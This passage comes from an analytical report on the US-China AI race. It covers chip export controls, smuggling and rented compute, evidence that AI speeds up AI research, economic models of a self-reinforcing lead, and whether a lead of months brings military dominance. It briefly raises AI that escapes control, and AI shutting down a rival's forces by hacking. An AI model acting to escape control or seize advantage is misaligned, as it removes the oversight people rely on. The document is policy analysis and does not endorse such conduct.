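Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, makes the most detailed case that controls could turn this advantage into a long lead.

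Anthropic argues that more compute means better models, and that clever methods can't replace chips because researchers find those methods by running experiments, which also use compute. American companies and their allies have far more compute, and the gap in new production is growing. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories would be falling behind without smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If the United States and its allies closed these routes, Chinese laboratories would have less compute for training and would get less out of distillation, which itself takes a minimum amount of compute. Anthropic concludes that the lead could then reach the 12 to 24 months it wants.

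It describes two versions of 2028. In the one it argues for, American laboratories release models that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write the rules for AI and secure their networks, and the lead attracts allies, customers and researchers who help to extend it. In the other version, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground by using its models more quickly than the United States does. Huawei and Alibaba also build cheap data centres around the world with older Chinese chips, which they can spare because American chips meet part of the demand at home.

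The last step is the weakest, because Anthropic publishes no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months. The step also holds only if smuggling, renting and distillation matter more than published ideas, whose spread chip controls cannot stop. The claim that Chinese laboratories are short of compute is much better supported. DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper that McGuire cites. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that a group of writers who visited Chinese AI companies in 2026 came away with the same impression. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry.

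### Substitutes, efficiency and electricity

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that shutting his company out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. He has an obvious interest in selling there, but *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times opinion article that mostly makes the case for controls, still calls this the strongest argument against them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published in October 2025 by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, offers some support. It reported that Chinese companies had begun running strong open-weight models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and training a few on domestic chips. It describes the link between the controls and faster Chinese chip production as a correlation.

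China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls. As Anthropic points out, its government had launched the Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years earlier. The government also protects Huawei's market by limiting how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy, so allowing American sales might not remove the protection that worries Huang. Huawei could also grow and still fall further behind Nvidia. Under McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei doubles its output every year, but that output falls as a share of Nvidia's. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. If he is right, this objection is weak against a plan for 2028 but much stronger against any hope of a permanent lead.

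Chinese laboratories have also learned to use their chips more efficiently. Hugging Face thinks the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations these laboratories have published. In November 2026 Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Such gains help a follower most when it can keep them to itself. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, American laboratories can use it too, and they will still have seven times the chips. Efficiency would close the gap only if extra compute stopped adding much ability, and few developers seem to expect this soon, since spending is growing on both sides.

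China's ample electricity helps it run less efficient chips. By Wang's count, it has added nearly ten times as much generating capacity as the United States since 2020. But it cannot make enough of those chips to close the gap.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The strongest evidence against the controls is the number of restricted chips Chinese companies have obtained. Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute.) The low end is based on indictments and investigative reporting, and the higher figures include an allowance for undetected smuggling.

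American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over smuggled Super Micro servers, weeks after detaining an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

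Renting was easier, because until November 2026 companies and officials generally treated it as legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the loophole to a rule of October 2023, which barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention Chinese companies using the chips over the internet. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of it on contracts of five to seven years.

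ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that China can use to train frontier models, because the rented clusters are much larger than those with Chinese chips. It puts the rented chips at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but warns that its numbers are only illustrative. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. His analysis supports Anthropic's claim that Chinese models owe some of their strength to American hardware.

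### A year of reversals

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted sales would cut the American advantage in 2026 production from at least 21:1 to between 6.7:1 and 1.2:1.

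In January 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China and said it would judge applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), sellers may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as they ship to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The same month, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the two moves together sent "mixed signals" about American goals.

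Very few H200s reached China. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made public data showing that companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the government approved more than 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that these approvals, from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. But Nvidia had delivered none by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments were "very few", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Loosening the controls therefore did little to narrow the compute gap in 2026, though Beijing's own restrictions may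 be part of the reason.

Policy then moved back towards control. Tom's Hardware reported that Kimi K3 was one reason, after Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand. In November Huang briefly resigned over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, which put more pressure on officials to act. On 16 November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later.

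The rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, even through an intermediary. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a tiny cluster by frontier standards, and it also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. VOA reports that some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

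ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but lists several weaknesses. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see. That exemption could be large if officials read it loosely, because a company that appears to be ByteDance, TikTok's owner, provides 69% of revenue at the operator of the two biggest sites in Johor, Malaysia. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export-control bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had pressed Congress for a law to change that. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and its head has been accused of stalling a crackdown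 on chip diversion.

Moonshot may be one of the companies the rule hurts most. It rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times reports that a person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip from around January 2027 to about the middle of that year. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors.

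ChinaTalk reached a similar figure by a different method. In its model, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would set China's frontier compute back by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so blocking about half would set it back by roughly six months. The lag in models would grow by less, because Chinese laboratories can still copy ideas and distil. Even adding the full six months to the current lag of four to nine months gives 10 to 15 months. Anthropic's 12 months is therefore possible if everything goes well for the controls, but 24 months would take much more than this rule.

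### What the controls have achieved

The United States' lead over China in compute has grown in recent years, while its lead in models has stayed fairly steady. Epoch found that the five big American companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, and that China's share fell over time. Chip controls seem to have helped keep the gap in models from closing, but not to have widened it. Supporters of the controls can fairly argue that China might have caught up completely without them, given its talent and what leaks from American laboratories, though nobody can test this.

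It is also unclear how much of the compute gap comes from the controls. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that American restrictions make compute about 60% more expensive for them. Four times 1.6 is 6.4, which is close to the sevenfold gap that Kahl and Wang describe. By this estimate, spending explains more of the gap than the controls do, and the United States would still have about four times as much compute without the controls. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips, in which case lifting the controls would close much more of the gap. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that both chip controls and limited capital hold Chinese laboratories back, especially the startups. Both probably matter, but the sources disagree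 about how much each contributes, and the case for controls depends heavily on the answer.

A government can also give up a lead that depends on its policies. In November 2025 the Trump administration suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies' affiliates, in exchange for China suspending its limits on rare-earth exports (The National Law Review, 2025). A month later it offered to allow sales of H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Neither decision was based on how close China was to catching up in AI.

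Congress is trying to make the controls harder to trade away. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December 2026 that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or similar monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. Another would press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools, though lawmakers have softened a ban on servicing machines that Chinese factories already have. The third would stop Nvidia from selling China anything as good as a Blackwell chip for at least 18 months. Unless Congress extends it, that ban could lapse in the middle of 2028, the year Anthropic expects the lead to matter most.

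## Could an early lead grow on its own?

Chip controls protect a lead only while governments keep them in place. Some people expect AI to produce a lead that needs no such protection because AI, unlike a steam engine, can help with the research that improves it. Anthropic's models already write much of the company's code. If this speeds up the leader's research, that research will go faster the further ahead the leader is, and a small lead could widen by itself.

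### How a six-month lag could become a large gap

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI speeds up AI research, so that progress feeds further progress. A company that hands more of its coding and experiments to its models gets the next model sooner, and that model can take over more of the work. The economist Li Gan puts this into a formula in a paper about agreements to pause AI, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*:

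pace of progress = θ × 10^F × √(research compute)

Here θ is a constant and F is the capability of the best model. F is 0 for AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so research with the second kind of model goes ten times as fast as with the first on the same compute. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. A leader at full speed then takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, with about 15 months for the first half and three for the second. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan takes several from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

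Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months later. At the start it is 0.06 behind. When the leader reaches 1, the formula puts the follower at about 0.29, which is 0.71 behind. The follower reaches 1 six months later. The lag stays at six months throughout, but the gap in ability grows about twelvefold before it closes. An intelligence explosion therefore makes a given lag matter more while it lasts. It lengthens the lag only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage, for example because it has less compute.

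### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that this process has started comes from Anthropic, which gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR relied heavily on test scores, including those of three unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

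METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. Reasoning models such as o1 don't easily explain it either, because OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, well inside METR's comparison period and a year before the speed-up began. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did find that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as others, and that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up it studied came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

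Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gains. It added that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

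Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 coding tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. Models have improved enormously since then, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps today, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports. Output measures can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

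METR's estimate surprised many forecasters. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had concluded from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

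The forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Most of their methods extend recent trends and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They changed their minds within three months, largely because of one partly redacted report about one company, and could not determine why their earlier model was wrong, so their forecast could easily change again.

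None of this yet shows that a country's lead is growing. Chinese laboratories can use AI in their own research too, and their lag has stayed fairly steady. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training an AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A research lead matters more to a country if it also makes the country richer. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions speculative and lightly held.

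Economies have recently grown at roughly steady rates, so two countries with the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could invest its output in more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. His simple formula for this is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. It means that an economy's growth rate is k times its output. Take two economies that do not trade, with outputs of 60 and 40, and choose k so that the larger one starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share has risen from 60% to 86%. Three years later it is 98%. Real growth can't follow this formula for long, because it soon gives infinite output. Davidson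 needs only that output eventually doubles every couple of years, and he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens the argument considerably. If the leader had 25% of world output, as the United States does now, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it together. The leader, or a trading bloc around it, must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if US output grew by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would rise to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

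Cutting itself off from trade would be expensive for any country, because chipmaking and other essential industries depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies that a leader with over half of world output could accept a brief but steep loss, or threaten to cut off trade to get a deal that kept it ahead.

Davidson is less sure that the leader could prevent copying. The leader's AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories, and the new technology would then be in Germany. American companies would compete to make such sales, and blocking them would reduce the companies' revenue and the country's output. He thinks it more plausible that the United States and its allies would block sales to authoritarian countries,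 extending the chip controls to AI itself, or that a small group would block sales after seizing power.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that leaks would stop during an intelligence explosion, because AI would replace the people who know the secrets and no human spy could join a company of AI researchers. A head start of years, or perhaps months, might then be enough even for a small country. But this would help only after AI had taken over nearly all the research. In the months before, people would still know the methods, and a spy could steal the models.

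Even a large economic lead might end when technology reaches its limits and other countries catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it is ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

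Davidson's argument depends on whether a lead reinforces itself faster than rivals can copy it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this question. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback widens the leader's advantage until the follower can't restore the balance. The definition covers only incomes and does not require that the leader be able to dominate its rival by force.

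The model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- *x*, the technology gap, is the difference in how productive each side's technology is.
- *z*, the deployment gap, is the difference in adoption, or how much of each economy's work AI does.
- *h*, the hardware gap, is the difference in chips, data centres and other equipment for running AI.

All three are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows (with the symbols slightly simplified):

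change in x = −a × x + β × z

change in z = −b × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h)

change in h = −c × h + μ × y

The decay rates *a*, *b* and *c* measure how quickly each gap closes by itself as the follower copies the leader's technology, adopts AI and builds its own data centres. If *a* is negative, the technology gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

The other letters represent feedbacks. β measures how much a country's AI improves from the data and experience gained by using it. ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage people to use more of it, and μ measures how much a richer country adds to its hardware. The τ term holds deployment back only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, meaning *z* is larger than *h*. β then multiplies *h* instead of *z*, because the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

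The income gap, *y*, is 0.3 × *k* + 0.7 × (*x* + *z*), where *k* is the gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machines, per person. If investment quickly follows productivity, this simplifies to *y* = *x* + *z*. If investment is slow, income gaps open more slowly, but an unstable system stays unstable as long as hardware is plentiful.

With plentiful hardware, only the first two equations decide whether a lead lasts. Suppose the technology gap stays at 1 for a while. It pushes the deployment gap up until decay offsets the push, at *z* = ρ/*b*. That deployment gap then pushes the technology gap up by β × ρ/*b* a year, while copying pulls it down by *a*. The push wins, and the lead feeds itself, when

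β × ρ > a × b

For an early lead to grow on its own, the product of the two feedbacks must exceed the product of the two decay rates. If both decay rates equal *d*, the gaps eventually grow at a steady rate of √(β × ρ) − *d* a year, or shrink if this is negative.

Sytsma gives sets of values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress runs into limits and leads fade. In the "development flywheel", no intelligence explosion happens and copying is fast, but the feedbacks are very strong. The table shows results for both cases when hardware is plentiful. In the last row, the leader's income starts 65% higher, with half the gap due to technology and half to deployment.

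| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rates (*a* and *b*) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Feedbacks (β and ρ) | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Feedbacks multiplied | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Decay rates multiplied | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Yearly growth of the gap | −0.18 | +0.7 |
| Time for the gap to halve or double | Halves in about four years | Doubles in about one year |
| Leader's income after three years | 34% higher | 59 times as high |

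The flywheel result is extreme because the gap is a logarithm, so each doubling of the gap squares the ratio between the two incomes. It also assumes that the leader never runs short of chips or power. When hardware limits deployment, the lead grows through investment instead, provided that β × μ > *a* × (*c* − μ). Sytsma's flywheel values, which include μ = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, meet this condition (0.09 > 0.02), but the gap grows at only about 0.15 a year and so doubles every four and a half years. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader, but it can also shut out the follower, who has less income to build hardware with.

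### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each run, the leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded, and investment was either fast or slow. Across the eight combinations, the gaps eventually closed in 20% to 24% of runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, a hundredfold income gap opened within 20 years, which would require the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year.

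In the remaining 16% to 38% of runs, the lead grew on its own, but too slowly to get that far. After 20 years, the leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30% higher. Sytsma counts them as decisive advantages because the gap would keep growing, but few governments would call a 30% lead dominance. A longer head start made the gaps more extreme but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

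Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through investment in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone, because a growing lead in deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage. In Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

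Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt after the leader's income had reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
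|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Late action did little against an intelligence explosion. In the runs where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Even when denial started much earlier, it prevented the gap only about a quarter of the time. The percentages for runs without an explosion are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

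Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this for an intelligence explosion, but less clearly without one, where moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap tripled the success rate. A follower would also need a way to restrict the leader's access to hardware. The United States can do this to China through chips, and China's nearest equivalent is its control of rare earths.

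### Why the shares are not probabilities

The 39% to 62% depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so it is not the chance that one country will dominate. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap widens or closes by itself (−*a* in the equations) evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5% of that range is above zero, the same share of runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Within Sytsma's ranges, all of those runs diverge whatever the other values are. More than half of the other 37.5% of runs converged.

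The published counts make it possible to roughly separate runs with an intelligence explosion from runs without one. Of the roughly 2,500 runs that should have included an explosion, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with roughly 5% of the 1,500 or so that should have had none. Someone who gives an explosion a 50% chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 42%, and someone who gives it a 10% chance would put it at about 13%. Both figures still depend on the other ranges, but most of the headline result comes from how often the simulations assumed an explosion.

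The top of the range, 0.50, depends on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automating research makes this four times as fast. The other assumptions are that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, that only the leader automates its research, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after leaks. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If the leader kept a tenth of the extra speed, the result would be about 0.2.

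Late-2026 evidence points to a smaller speed-up than fourfold. Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report, and with that figure the same formula gives about 0.12. In the model, that is enough for a lead to grow on its own, but only if the follower gets no speed-up.

The bottom of the range may still understate the speed of copying. At −0.30, the technology gap takes more than two years to halve even without any feedback. In Gan's calibration, leaks alone close almost 11% of the gap in AI capability each month, a decay rate of about 1.3 a year. This difference can determine whether a lead grows on its own. Suppose both feedbacks are 0.4 and the deployment gap decays at 0.2 a year. The feedbacks then multiply to 0.16, which is above the 0.06 needed for the lead to grow at Sytsma's fastest rate of copying but below the 0.26 needed at Gan's. Gan's figure is fitted to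 other people's judgements, and Sytsma's technology gap also covers things that spread more slowly than AI models. But the American lead in models is still only months long, which looks more like fast copying than slow.

As Sytsma acknowledges, nobody has measured either feedback for AGI. The simulations draw values for both uniformly from 0 to 1 because no earlier technology offers a guide. The model also keeps every rate constant however large the gap gets, although in practice a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up got stronger as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but stable instead of widening forever.

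Some of the model's other simplifications could help either side. It has only two blocs and leaves out alliances. Trade could narrow or widen the gap. The model also assumes that AI can do any human job and that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage remains possible when AI is an imperfect substitute for people, though the timing changes. A serious accident, or AI that escaped control, could end a race that the model treats as purely economic.

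### What could slow the leader down

Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last. In Gan's formula, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so if both sides have equally good models, a leader with seven times the follower's compute researches about 2.6 times as fast. For an intelligence explosion to continue, better models have to speed up research more than these diminishing returns slow it down. METR saw no evidence of significant limits in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in its conclusion.

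The need for physical production probably slows economic dominance more than it slows software progress. A model can improve quickly, but factories, power stations and robots take time to build. Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI, although he later thought a faster pace was more plausible. If his first estimate was right, a leader with better AI would need several years to build a large industrial lead, and a follower only months behind in AI would have time to copy the models and expand its own industry.

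The follower may also start an explosion of its own. Chinese labs no more than a year behind American ones would probably learn to automate their research soon after the Americans did, unless they lacked the compute. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from leaks. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because leaks dwindle as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

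## Would a lead of months bring military dominance?

Even in Sytsma's simulations with an intelligence explosion, the leader typically needed about ten years to open a hundredfold gap in income. People who think an AI lead could permanently settle a rivalry usually expect the leader to turn better models, perhaps within months, into weapons its rival cannot counter.

### The case for dominance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the chance of a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the first project to get there would probably finish before any rival had started. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, either outcome would be possible.

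Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

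He expects superintelligence to produce such a lead much faster. Billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so being ahead by "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in 1991.

If a decade brings a century of progress, a lead of years could bring military dominance, but a lead of months would not. Two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the size of the gap in the Gulf War. Six months would be worth about five years, and armies five years apart in technology fight on fairly even terms. For six months to be worth 20 to 30 years, military research would have to run 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks "mere months" could be decisive for a different reason. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate human-level AI from far better AI, and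 he suggests that the better system might shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone, before anyone had built new weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that the only country with superintelligence could overpower others as completely as the Spanish conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The comparison is looser than it sounds, because Hernán Cortés needed two years, a smallpox epidemic and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies to take the Aztec capital.

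They also distinguish two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over China or the United States, since both have nuclear weapons.

### From a better model to a working force

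American companies had already designed and mass-produced the weapons used to beat Iraq, and American troops had trained with them for years. A country that gains a better AI model would still have to design and mass-produce weapons that use it and train its troops with them.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon describes the steps between designing a weapon with AI and using it in battle. Even if AI designs an excellent swarm of drones, people still have to build the factories and start production. The armed forces then have to make the drones usable by units in battle, which takes thousands more decisions by people who disagree and who know different things. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its whole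 arms industry more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on how well its government and society work than on its AI.

Some uses skip most of these steps. An intelligence agency that already has years of satellite images could give them to a better model the same week, and a military hacking unit could use a new model almost as quickly. A lead of months is therefore worth most for software, and much less where the leader has to build satellites or interceptors, which takes years.

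Rivals also notice when a country builds new military equipment. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a country can see an adversary filling the ocean with sensors and respond, but may never learn that the adversary has become much better at analysing the data it already collects.

In conventional war, a lead of months could matter a good deal without bringing dominance. Fearon compares it to Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground while the other side watches. Technological superiority also does not guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

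### Why a disarming strike is so hard

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which no country can safely invade even though it has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the stronger side usually won a conflict between major powers. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the prize may outbid a stronger opponent.

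To gain military dominance, an AI leader would have to take away its rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this and how the defender could respond.

| Route | How AI could help the attacker | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy every weapon at once | Combine sonar, radar and satellite data to find submarines and truck-mounted missiles | Decoys, jamming, nets over roads, faster trucks |
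| Disable command and communications | Find flaws in software, track mobile command posts | Duplicate networks, bunkers 700 metres deep, standing orders to retaliate |
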